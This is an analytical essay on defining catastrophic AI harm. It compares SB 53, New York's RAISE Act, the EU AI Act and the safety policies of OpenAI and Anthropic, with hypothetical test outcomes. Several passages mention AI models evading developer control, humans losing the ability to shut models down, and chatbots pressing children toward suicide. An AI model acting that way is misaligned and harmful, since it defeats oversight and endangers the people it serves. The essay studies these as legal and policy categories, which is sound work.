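# Can catastrophic AI outcomes be defined without contested moral premises?

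## What it would take for a definition to be free of contested moral premises

A catastrophic AI outcome is, roughly, an extremely large harm that artificial intelligence causes or helps to cause. Legislators, AI companies, forecasters and philosophers all use some version of this idea, but they disagree about how large the harm must be. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, treats a risk as catastrophic if, among other conditions, a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The AI company Anthropic gives no number in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing the gravest dangers. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples.

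Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the California law, so it assesses its models under two meanings of the same phrase. Researchers have added others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophic harm, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the word only for risks that affect about 10% of the global population (about 800 million people). That is 16 million times the California law's threshold of 50, although the two figures don't measure the same thing, since a person can be affected by a disaster and survive it.

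The choice of definition affects both legal duties and forecasts. Under the California law, a developer that discovers harm from a catastrophic risk must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The largest developers must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing such risks. A harm outside the definition creates neither duty, unless it falls under another heading of the act. In forecasting, two people who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 30% and 1% may agree on how likely every outcome is, if one sets the threshold at 50 deaths and the other at 800 million.

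The line between catastrophic and lesser harms also affects whose work gets attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that researchers who define their field by catastrophic harms marginalize work on bias, privacy and economic harm, and keep the people who do that work out of policy discussions. They want the field to cover all harms from AI systems and to judge each effort to reduce them on its merits. Those who do draw a line often leave it unclear. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both critics and proponents of the idea that AI poses an existential risk switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without saying whether they mean different things.

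### Descriptive definitions and thick terms

A descriptive definition is one that people can apply by establishing facts, without judging what is good or bad. "An event that kills more than 50 people" is an example. A coroner who thought the victims deserved to die would count the same number of deaths as one who mourned them.

A thick term both describes and evaluates. Pekka Väyrynen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, gives the example of "selfish". Someone who calls an act selfish means that it is bad in some way and that the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree. A believer in unrestrained capitalism may agree that she put herself first, see nothing wrong with it, and object to the word. Definitions of AI catastrophe contain many thick terms, such as "severe", "domination" and "desirable".

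"Descriptive" is a clearer label than "thin" for definitions that leave values out, because "thin" has two nearly opposite uses. Some writers apply it to these definitions, but moral philosophers use it for words like "good", "wrong" and "ought", which evaluate while describing almost nothing. The philosophers' usage comes from Bernard Williams's 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. Williams seems to have taken the contrasting label "thick" from "thick description", a phrase of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz adapted. A thick description in Ryle's and Geertz's sense need not evaluate anything.

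In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts. "More than 50 people die" passes this test, but "the future loses a large part of its value" fails.

Many words fall between those two and are hard to sort. Väyrynen reports a suggestion by Frank Jackson that the descriptive terms are just a big list of the terms people would generally place on the "is" side of the is–ought divide, and that "honest" may have no definite place on it. Legal language raises the same difficulty. David Enoch and Kevin Toh have suggested that legal statements often express concepts that seem thick, such as "crime". The California definition refers to several crimes, to "serious" injury and to "meaningful" human oversight. A legislature or a court can replace such a word with a checklist, so that a serious injury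 becomes, say, one that keeps the victim in hospital for more than two days. Anyone can then apply the word by looking at hospital records, but the legislature or court still has to choose the two-day threshold.

### Three questions for every definition

A moral judgement can therefore enter a definition in two ways. The wording may require the judgement, so that nobody can apply the definition without making it. Or the judgement may influence the choice of wording, but people can then apply the definition without making it themselves. Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science, draws a similar contrast for research on happiness and health in LSE's *Value-Added Science*. She separates the judgement that well-being is worth studying from the judgement about what it is to be well, which becomes part of the definition of the thing under study.

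Three questions bring both kinds of judgement into view:

1. The wording question: does anyone need a moral judgement to apply the definition's words?
2. The line question: what moral judgement explains why the line falls here and not somewhere else?
3. The dissent question: who reasonably rejects that judgement?

The California threshold does fairly well on the wording question, apart from "serious" and "meaningful", but the line question is harder for it. An analysis for the California State Assembly gave the threshold in an earlier draft as more than 100 deaths, so the number was open to choice. Advances in computing could not show that 50 was the wrong number. The act requires a yearly review of definitions to keep pace with the technology, and that review covers "frontier model" but not "catastrophic risk".

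A law needs some numerical threshold, and the choice of 50 victims over 100 may reflect little more than bargaining, since the fifty-first victim doesn't change the moral character of an event. Choosing which harms to count involves weightier judgements. A definition that counts only deaths, injuries and property damage leaves out lost liberty, and if it counts them one incident at a time, it also leaves out harm that builds up slowly. A definition can therefore be worded in purely factual terms and still reflect a view about what matters most, because someone has to select which facts it includes.

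According to Greaves, someone who replaces evaluative language with descriptive language draws on their own moral and factual beliefs about which cases are important, so a person with other beliefs may find that the new definition no longer matches the old one. Under an evaluative definition, people agree that catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events count. A descriptive definition settles which events count and shifts the disagreement to how bad they are. Greaves sees no clear advantage either way, but a descriptive definition is surely better for a court or a forecasting tournament, because a judge or organiser has to decide whether the event happened and can leave its badness to others.

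All this rests on Hume's law, the principle that no conclusion about what anyone ought to do follows from factual premises alone. If it holds, the fact that an event killed 60 people entails that a company should have prevented it only when combined with a moral premise, however obvious that premise may be. Philippa Foot challenged the principle in 1958 with the word "rude". She argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude, so a plain fact yields a condemnation. A common reply is that the same argument could be made with "lewd", yet a person can consistently agree that something is an overt sexual display and decline to condemn it. Väyrynen doubts that this reply settles the matter for ordinary words, because the act may be lewd whether or not anyone likes the term. The reply is stronger when applied to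 a stipulated definition, because defining "catastrophe" as more than 50 deaths can fix what the word refers to but not what everyone else must disapprove of.

A stipulated definition needs no contested moral premise if it is used only as a label. A statistician may write "let a catastrophe be any event that kills more than 50 people" and count such events by decade. A reader who dislikes the word can substitute "type K event" without losing anything. But once someone attaches a consequence to the label, such as a duty to report or a share of a research budget, its users are committed to the view that events meeting the definition deserve treatment that other events do not, and that view needs a defence.

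The same point arises in a dispute about the science of well-being. Alexandrova calls an empirical generalisation a "mixed claim" if it is about something whose definition relies on a normative standard. "Releasing a model's weights raises the risk of catastrophe" would be one, if "catastrophe" carries an evaluation. An obvious repair is to make the claim conditional, as in "If a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 50 people, then releasing the weights raises the risk of one." In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova argues that science should keep mixed claims and adopt principles to govern their use. Peters replies that the conditional version loses nothing of epistemic value. Peters looks right about forecasters, because the probability of more than 50 deaths is the same whether or not one accepts the definition. But regulators have to act, and to act on the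 conditional they must accept the definition, or at least treat it as good enough.

The dissent question keeps the inquiry from becoming trivial, because only contested moral premises cause difficulty. The claim that 50 violent deaths are bad is also a moral judgement, but a definition can rest on it without difficulty because hardly anyone rejects it. Calling a dissenter "reasonable" is itself a judgement, so the standard should be modest. A reasonable dissenter knows the relevant facts and has a developed argument that others in the field take seriously. Harding and Kirk-Giannini meet this standard when they reject a special field for catastrophic harms. The philosophers Greaves cites who doubt that human extinction would be very bad also meet it.

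A definition could be free of contested moral premises in two ways. First, its wording could be factual and its threshold chosen for a non-moral reason, as when a statistician picks a round number. Second, it could involve moral judgements, in its wording or in the reasons behind it, as long as no reasonable person rejects any of them.

### Five test outcomes

Whether a definition is free of contested moral premises depends on what it includes and leaves out, which is easiest to see with fixed cases. Each of the five imaginary cases below separates things that usually go together in discussions of disaster.

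- (A) A pathogen designed with AI help kills 30 million people in a year, and society recovers.
- (B) People live long and well, but AI systems make every major decision and people cannot take control back.
- (C) Humans die out over two centuries because they choose to have few children, and they leave behind conscious AI successors with good lives.
- (D) AI tools secure a permanent world dictatorship while living standards rise.
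- (E) Faulty AI medical advice causes 100,000 deaths, in 5,000 separate incidents of 20 deaths each.

Outcome A is a useful case because almost everyone would call it a catastrophe, yet it is temporary. Thirty million deaths is 600,000 times the California number but only about 0.4% of humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reserves its gravest category, existential risk, for losses from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Anyone who ranks permanent losses above A has to explain why the loss to later generations outweighs the deaths of so many people now living.

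Outcome E involves far fewer deaths than A, though still 2,000 times the California number, and no single incident in it comes near 50 deaths. A person who judges outcomes by total deaths will find E much worse than one explosion that kills 60. Someone else may answer that a concentrated disaster does additional damage, because it can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a town, and that scattered errors are a matter for medical regulators. Both positions are reasonable, and a definition that requires a "single incident" favors the second.

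Nobody has to die in outcomes B and D. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful agency as separate aspects of a future that need not be measurable on the same scale, and concludes that mortality alone cannot measure how severe an existential outcome is. B and D leave survival and civilisational capacity intact but take away most meaningful agency. No human has power in B, whereas a few humans have all of it in D, so a definition that refers to *humanity* losing control may cover B and miss D.

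The usual reason for dreading such futures is also absent from both outcomes. Most people live in very poor conditions under the permanent totalitarian regime that Greaves lists among the possible catastrophes, but in D they grow richer. Whether they are also better off depends on whether freedom is part of a good life or merely a means to one, the sort of question Alexandrova has in mind when she says that defining well-being means taking a stand. Swoboda and colleagues propose that "existential risk" should mean primarily the risk of human extinction, which would normally exclude both B and D.

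Outcome C would count as a catastrophe if extinction is all that matters, although nobody in it dies early or against their will. Greaves holds that, from an impartial point of view, the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by artificial beings need not be a catastrophe if the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Someone with a particular attachment to humankind can accept all the facts of Outcome C and still regard the end of humankind as the worst loss imaginable. Whether an AI system could be conscious is a hard question, but Outcome C includes the assumption that these successors are, so that any remaining disagreement about it is moral.

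## Two laws: deaths and dollars in California, rights in the European Union

California and the European Union both define the gravest AI harms in law. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold by the number of people harmed and the dollar value of the damage. The EU's 2024 AI Act gives no number of victims and refers instead to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. California's definition is close to descriptive, while the EU's openly uses thick terms. Both depend on moral judgements, but California's are harder to notice because most of them concern what the definition leaves out.

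### California's definition, clause by clause

A harm counts under California's law only if it meets three conditions: it is large enough, it comes from a single incident, and the AI model behaved in one of three listed ways. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the size of the harm and the kinds of behaviour as if any one of them were enough. The statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires all three conditions.

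The definition opens with a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, "will materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the main cause, and the act sets no probability for "foreseeable" or "material". Most people would call a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths material and the same chance of a lost parcel immaterial, so whether a risk is material depends partly on how bad the harm would be. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called the definition vague and said it lacked "clear and objective thresholds", according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor. That complaint applies much more to these opening words than to the numbers that follow.

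The first number applies to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". Each person counts equally, regardless of age, nationality or even responsibility for the attack. Most people accept this principle, but some informed people criticize it. Health economists often count years of life instead of lives, which gives the death of a 20-year-old more weight than the death of an 80-year-old. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried something similar in a 2002 analysis of an air pollution plan, which included an estimate that valued people over 70 at 37% less than younger adults. Opponents called this the "senior death discount", and the agency dropped it the next year.

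Under this clause, serious injuries to 51 people meet the threshold just as 51 deaths do, and the act doesn't define "serious". Officials who have to compare the two usually see a large difference. When the US Department of Transportation judges road projects, it values preventing a "serious" injury at about a tenth of preventing a death. A defender of the California rule could reply that a warning system should not wait to find out who survives. That is a good reason to require reporting, but it doesn't make the two harms equally bad.

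The alternative to 50 victims is more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". This test measures loss by market value, so the same disaster counts for more where people own more. A fire that destroys 1,000 houses worth $1.1 million each passes the threshold. A fire that destroys 10,000 houses worth $80,000 each does not, although ten times as many families lose their homes. Economists who think a dollar matters more to a poor person would weight the losses by income, as the British Treasury's guidance on public spending allows officials to do. The threshold is also not adjusted for inflation. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion will buy in ten years what $744 million buys today, so the property threshold will fall in real terms while the threshold of 50 victims stays the same.

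Under a separate section of the act's text in AGORA, a loss in the value of equity is not damage to property, so a $500 billion fall in the stock market caused by a model's release would not be a catastrophe under the act. The rule is useful because a good new product often lowers the value of competing companies. But it also excludes losses that would ruin people whose pensions are in shares.

The model must also have behaved in one of three ways. It must have given "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The list does not include simple error. If a model that runs a power grid makes a mistake and 500 people freeze to death, the toll is ten times the threshold,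 but nobody would call the mistake murder, and the act probably doesn't cover it. The list reflects a judgement that harm through weapons, crime or loss of control deserves special attention that equal harm through malfunction does not. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would want a further reason for treating the two differently.

If a criminal gang directs a model through an attack on hospital computers, the gang itself provides human oversight. On a natural reading, the words about oversight therefore exclude the attack from the definition, however many patients die. The definition still covers a gang that uses the same model to build a biological weapon. An earlier version of the bill, from July 2025, was broader and covered the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack".

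The definition also has three exclusions. One, which is hard to object to, removes harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Another removes information that anyone could get in much the same form without an AI model, so that the model is judged only on what it adds to the information already available. Ordinary morality is often stricter. For example, knowingly handing a murderer a knife is wrong even if he could easily buy one nearby.

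The last exclusion removes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Suppose a frontier model selects targets without meaningful human oversight and 60 civilians die. The deaths may count if an allied army is using the model, but the same deaths do not count if the US Army is using it lawfully. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The reason may be jurisdictional rather than moral, because the US Constitution gives states little power to regulate the federal government. Someone who thinks governments are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe will still think the definition misses the main case.

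The act also requires developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, or any theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its trained parameters), if this causes death or bodily injury to even one person. The fifty-victim threshold mainly affects what the largest companies must plan for, assess and publish in advance.

### From 100 victims to 50

In early July 2025 the bill still set the threshold at more than 100 people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, reprints the bill with proposed amendments, one of which lowers the number to 50. That amendment appears under the heading "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". The analysis explains several other changes at length, such as a new revenue threshold for developers, but gives no reason for this one. Its summary still refers to 100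 deaths.

The later record doesn't give a reason either. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on September 11, lists later changes made in response to opponents, including the exemptions for lawful federal activity, equity losses and publicly available information. Nearly all of these changes narrow the bill. Cutting the threshold from 100 victims to 50 widens it, so opponents probably didn't prompt the cut. The committee presented its July amendments as a whole as a way to strengthen accountability, and a lower threshold would fit that aim, but this is a guess. At the September hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), one of the bill's sponsors said that the last round of amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties, but nobody mentioned the number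 of victims.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the bill's definition of "critical harm" as of that June covered "mass casualties", without saying how many, or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes. It also covered other grave harms to public safety "of comparable severity". Nobody could apply that phrase without judging how bad a harm was, so the definition failed the wording question. But the phrase could also cover disasters that the drafters had not foreseen. The legislature gave up that breadth for precision in SB 53, which has no such clause and so excludes terrible events of an unlisted kind.

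New York also lowered its casualty threshold from 100 to 50. In 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, with a threshold of 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The causal test was stricter than California's. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of those activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it in the new year, largely to match California's language, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's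 alert, compares the two states' thresholds, which still differed at that point.

The difference has since disappeared. The rewritten act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the original text and adopts California's definition almost word for word, including the threshold of "more than fifty people", the single-incident requirement and the exemption for lawful federal activity. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-supported research consortium, and academic research at New York's universities. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. Hochul signed this version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to another law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewrite also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's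 *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York seems to have taken its threshold of 50 from California for the sake of uniformity. That is a sensible, non-moral reason, but it doesn't explain why California chose 50, and nobody there recorded a reason.

### Scattered deaths

California halved the number of victims required but also limited which victims could be counted together. The July bill had covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The act covers harm from a single incident and doesn't define "incident". If one faulty software update causes separate fatal errors at 5,000 hospitals, a lawyer could argue that there was one incident or that there were 5,000. SB 1047 had avoided this problem for attacks on critical infrastructure by counting damage "over multiple related incidents".

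At the September hearing, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, mentioned cases in which chatbots had tried to get children to kill themselves. He called such a death "catastrophic for that family" and said that it "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". It is very hard to see how it could under the enacted wording, because the deaths happen one at a time.

There is a respectable tradition behind such rules. Safety engineers often set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. They plot the number of deaths, N, against F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, and draw a line that a plant's curve must stay below. The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants is

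F = 10^-3 / N^2.

It tolerates an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years and an accident with 100 or more deaths once in 10 million years. An accident with ten times the deaths must therefore be a hundred times rarer. If every death weighed the same, a limit ten times stricter would be enough. In its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive judges the risk of a single accident with 50 or more deaths intolerable if it is more frequent than once in 5,000 years. The match with California's number is probably a coincidence.

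The usual defence of these limits is that a concentrated disaster does extra damage, including to public trust. Critics accept this but deny that the number of deaths measures the extra damage. Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that the social impact of an accident depends heavily on what people learn from it. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time but changed the nuclear industry, while a bus crash that kills 30 people may change nothing. If the extra damage is what matters, a regulator should estimate it directly.

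Fairness also raises an objection, which the decision analyst Ralph Keeney put in mathematical form in 1980. Suppose two people face a danger, and a regulator can choose how to distribute it. Under the first plan, one of them will certainly die and the other is safe. Under the second, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. Both plans lead to one death on average. The second shares the risk equally, but it carries a 25% chance that both people die, which cannot happen under the first. Anyone who prefers the second plan because it is fairer accepts a greater chance of the larger accident. A strict aversion to large accidents therefore conflicts with sharing risk equally, and both positions have reasonable defenders.

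California's rule goes further than any of these engineering limits. The Dutch formula gives scattered deaths less weight than deaths in a crowd, while California's single-incident clause gives them none. The best defence of the clause is that product liability, medical regulation and consumer law cover harms that come one at a time, and SB 53 covers the rest. This defence holds as long as those other laws work. It implies that "catastrophic" here indicates which law applies more than how bad the harm is.

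### The implied price of a death

A definition that names both deaths and dollars invites a calculation. If 50 deaths and $1 billion in lost property are equally bad, one death is as bad as a loss of

$1 billion / 50 = $20 million.

New York's original thresholds give $10 million by the same method. Both states halved the number of victims but kept the dollar threshold the same, which doubled the implied price of a death, though there is no sign that anyone intended this. Because a serious injury counts the same as a death, its implied price is also $20 million.

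US agencies have an official figure to compare with this, the value of a statistical life. Economists derive it from what people will pay, or give up in wages, for small reductions in their risk of death, so it is not a price for any particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to lower their own risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used that figure for 2024.

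Other definitions in this field allow the same calculation. OpenAI's safety policy refers to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, which means at least 2,000 deaths or $200 billion. A 2026 question from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a forecasting survey, uses 50 deaths or $100 billion. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set no exact threshold in their introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), but they wrote that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would be too little for a global catastrophe and that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion would be enough. Both pairs come to $1 million per death, or about $1.5 million in 2024 prices.

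| Definition | Deaths | Money | Implied price of one death | Multiple of the official US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million | 0.1 |
| RAISE Act, original text | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | 0.7 |
| *US Department of Transportation (2024)* | – | – | *$13.7 million* | *1* |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act as amended | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | 1.5 |
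| OpenAI, lowest reading | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million | 7 |
| LEAP question (2026) | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion | 146 |

(The first multiple allows for inflation since 2008.)

The highest implied price of a life is 2,000 times the lowest. But an "or" threshold need not imply any exchange rate between deaths and dollars, so this gap doesn't show that LEAP's forecasters value life 2,000 times as highly as Bostrom and Ćirković. An airline may charge extra for a bag that weighs more than 23 kilograms or measures more than 158 centimetres, but this doesn't imply that one kilogram is worth about seven centimetres, because each limit has its own purpose. A legislature can likewise choose a number of victims that would alarm the public and, separately, a financial loss that would strain insurers.

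If deaths and dollars can be added together, the California definition cannot mark a line of equal badness. At $20 million per death, an incident with 50 deaths and exactly $1 billion in damage is as bad as one with 100 deaths and no damage. It falls outside the definition because neither figure exceeds its threshold, yet an incident with 51 deaths and no damage falls inside. The incident with 50 deaths is the worse of these two at any price per death below $1 billion. An exchange rate would require a different rule, in which a large loss of property could make up for a shortfall in deaths.

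The calculation is still useful for testing what people are prepared to defend. Anyone who says that both thresholds mark "the same level of severity" is committed to the implied price and should be ready to explain it. California's legislators need to claim only that each threshold is a sufficient reason to file a report, which doesn't commit them to that price and is easier to defend.

### Rights and society as a whole

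The European Union's AI Act has two terms that cover what California calls "catastrophic risk", and neither is defined by a number of deaths or dollars. "Systemic risk" refers to harm that might happen, and applies to the most capable general-purpose models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks). "Serious incident" refers to harm that has already happened.

Article 3 of the act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models. The risk must have a "significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products that other companies build on a model. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its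 training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. Its developer must then assess and reduce the systemic risks, and track and report serious incidents.

That definition sets a precise threshold for computing power but none for harm. The preamble gives a rough idea of scale when it mentions chain reactions that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Anyone applying the definition still has to decide whether an effect is "negative", whether an impact is "significant" and what is bad for society as a whole, so the wording does little to avoid contested moral premises.

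"Serious incident" is more concrete. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to meet the European definition. Harm to the environment counts even if nobody owns what was harmed, and a violation of rights counts even if nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. California's definition has no equivalent to the environmental or rights provisions. The European text has no list of prohibited behaviour, so an accidental malfunction counts as much as an attack.

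The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the act. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that every signatory with a model of this class must examine:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
2. loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
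3. cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated cyberattacks;
4. harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The first three resemble California's list, but the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk in its own right, while in California a model's evading control counts only if it could harm more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. Harmful manipulation has no counterpart in California and is the most evaluative of the four. Election campaigns, public health advertisements and cults all try to change what people believe. Calling one of them harmful manipulation implies that it influences people in a way they have reason to resent, and people who agree on every fact about a campaign may disagree about that.

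Signatories must also look for other risks to health, safety, security, rights and society, and set their own levels of acceptable risk. The act thus lets companies, supervised by the Commission's AI Office, partly decide the number that California's legislators wrote into their statute.

Like California's law, the EU's AI Act has an exemption, which covers AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. It is wider than California's because it includes private contractors and every government, but it is also narrower because most civilian government activity remains subject to the Act.

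### What legal authority can settle

The EU doesn't claim that its terms are neutral. The act's first article commits it to a high level of protection for the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has had the same legal force as the EU's treaties since 2009. The drafters therefore decided where to draw the line by explicitly appealing to rights that they hold to matter and that the Union has bound itself to protect. It remains open whether this removes the moral dispute or only determines who decides it.

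The Charter makes the definitions easier to use. A breach of "obligations under Union law" is a legal fact, so an official who thinks privacy is overrated can still establish it from statutes and judgments. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a meat-eater who tells a vegetarian friend "you shouldn't eat that, it has meat in it". The meat-eater speaks correctly from the vegetarian's point of view without sharing it, and lawyers routinely speak from the law's point of view in the same way. Officials can therefore apply "fundamental rights" partly by consulting the law, even though it looks like a thick term that only someone who shares its values could apply. No such body of law defines "negative effects on society as a whole", so an official's own values can influence that judgment more.

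But pointing to the checklist doesn't refute someone who thinks it contains the wrong things. Article 2 of the Charter forbids the death penalty, while California's statutes still provide for it, although the governor suspended executions in 2019. If legal authority settled moral disputes, capital punishment would be wrong in Paris and permissible in Sacramento, and a Parisian and a Californian who argued about it would not really disagree. Even within the Union, Article 52 allows limits on most rights where they are necessary and proportionate, so a judge has to weigh privacy against security when they conflict, and informed people weigh them differently.

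The history of SB 53 is a simpler example of the same point. In early July 2025, an incident with 75 deaths would have fallen short of the bill's threshold. An amendment then lowered the threshold, so the same incident would have exceeded it. The legislature had full authority to make this change, but no one would say the change made 75 deaths any worse.

Legal authority is valuable because it can give people a reason to accept a definition they disagree with. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that people need law because they have to act together even while they disagree about justice. A citizen who would have preferred a threshold of 100 victims, or a different list of rights, has a reason to accept the result of a fair procedure that the other side might have lost. This gives companies a reason to comply and officials a reason to enforce the law. But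 a philosopher in Brazil, a forecaster, or an AI company deciding how to spend its research budget stands outside the procedure, so it gives them no reason to accept the definition, and they may want to know what would really be a catastrophe. It also gives little reason to people who would bear the harm but had no vote, and most of the world's population had no vote in California or the European Union.

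A contested premise is therefore less of a problem in a law than elsewhere, because a legislature has a recognised right to choose among reasonable views. Some people still reject the premise, however. For the EU's definitions, they include utilitarians, who value rights only for their effects on welfare, and people more strongly attached to free speech, who regard state supervision of "manipulation" as the greater danger.

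### The five test outcomes under the two laws

The table applies California's definition of "catastrophic risk" and the EU's definition of "systemic risk" to the five imaginary outcomes, assuming each involves a model large enough to fall under both laws.

| Outcome | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A: AI-designed pathogen kills 30 million | Yes | Yes |
| B: AI systems make every major decision, irreversibly, and people live well | No | Probably |
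| C: voluntary extinction with happy AI successors | No | Unclear |
| D: permanent dictatorship with rising living standards | No | Yes, with an exemption for national security |
| E: 100,000 deaths from bad medical advice, 20 at a time | No | Yes |

California's legislators had cases like Outcome A in mind, but the law covers even Outcome A only if the model gave expert-level help and the same information was not available elsewhere.

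California's law does not cover Outcome E, for two reasons. Twenty deaths per incident are too few, and faulty advice is not among the kinds of behaviour the law lists, so Outcome E would still be excluded if the words "single incident" were removed. In the EU, each death makes its incident a serious incident, and errors that spread through thousands of clinics are a clear example of a negative effect on public health at scale.

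In Outcome B the AI systems may well have evaded human control, but California also requires a large number of victims or a large loss of property, and B has neither. Even the act's separate duty to report loss of control applies only if at least one person is injured. The Code of Practice comes closer to covering B, because people there can no longer direct or shut down the systems that govern them. But it may still not cover B, because it refers to losing control of *a model*, and people in B may have gradually handed over power to thousands of models, each working as its makers intended.

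If the dictator in outcome D comes to power through the US federal government, whether California's definition covers the outcome could depend on the word "lawful". California exempts the federal government's lawful activity, and a dictator who controls the legislature and the courts decides what is lawful. The European definition covers the destruction of democracy and political rights, however rich people become. Its weakness is the exemption for national security, because a regime would probably classify its surveillance tools that way.

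California's definition clearly excludes Outcome C, because nobody in it dies from anything an AI system did. The European text gives no clear answer. No right in the Charter obliges people to have children, and no one's rights are violated in C. Whether C involves a negative effect on "the society as a whole" depends on whether it is bad for a society to end by its own choice, leaving successors it may regard as its heirs. A court would have to take a position on the value of humanity's survival to apply those words, and neither the act nor the Charter contains one.

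## Company safety policies: OpenAI's number and Anthropic's plain meaning

AI companies wrote their own definitions of catastrophe before either law existed. They use these definitions to decide which dangers to test a new model for and which to leave to their ordinary rules on misuse. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, covered large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes, and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used the same dollar figure but described the human toll more vaguely, as the "severe harm or death of many individuals".

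OpenAI has since adopted a number, and Anthropic has replaced its figures with a plain meaning. Version 2 of OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), changed "many individuals" to "thousands of people". In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* added a second definition for legal purposes. In version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition.

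| Policy | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths (an example) | Hundreds of billions of dollars (an example) |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Severe harm or death of "many" | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
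| OpenAI, May 2026, for legal purposes | Systemic risk | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion in property |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No number | No number |

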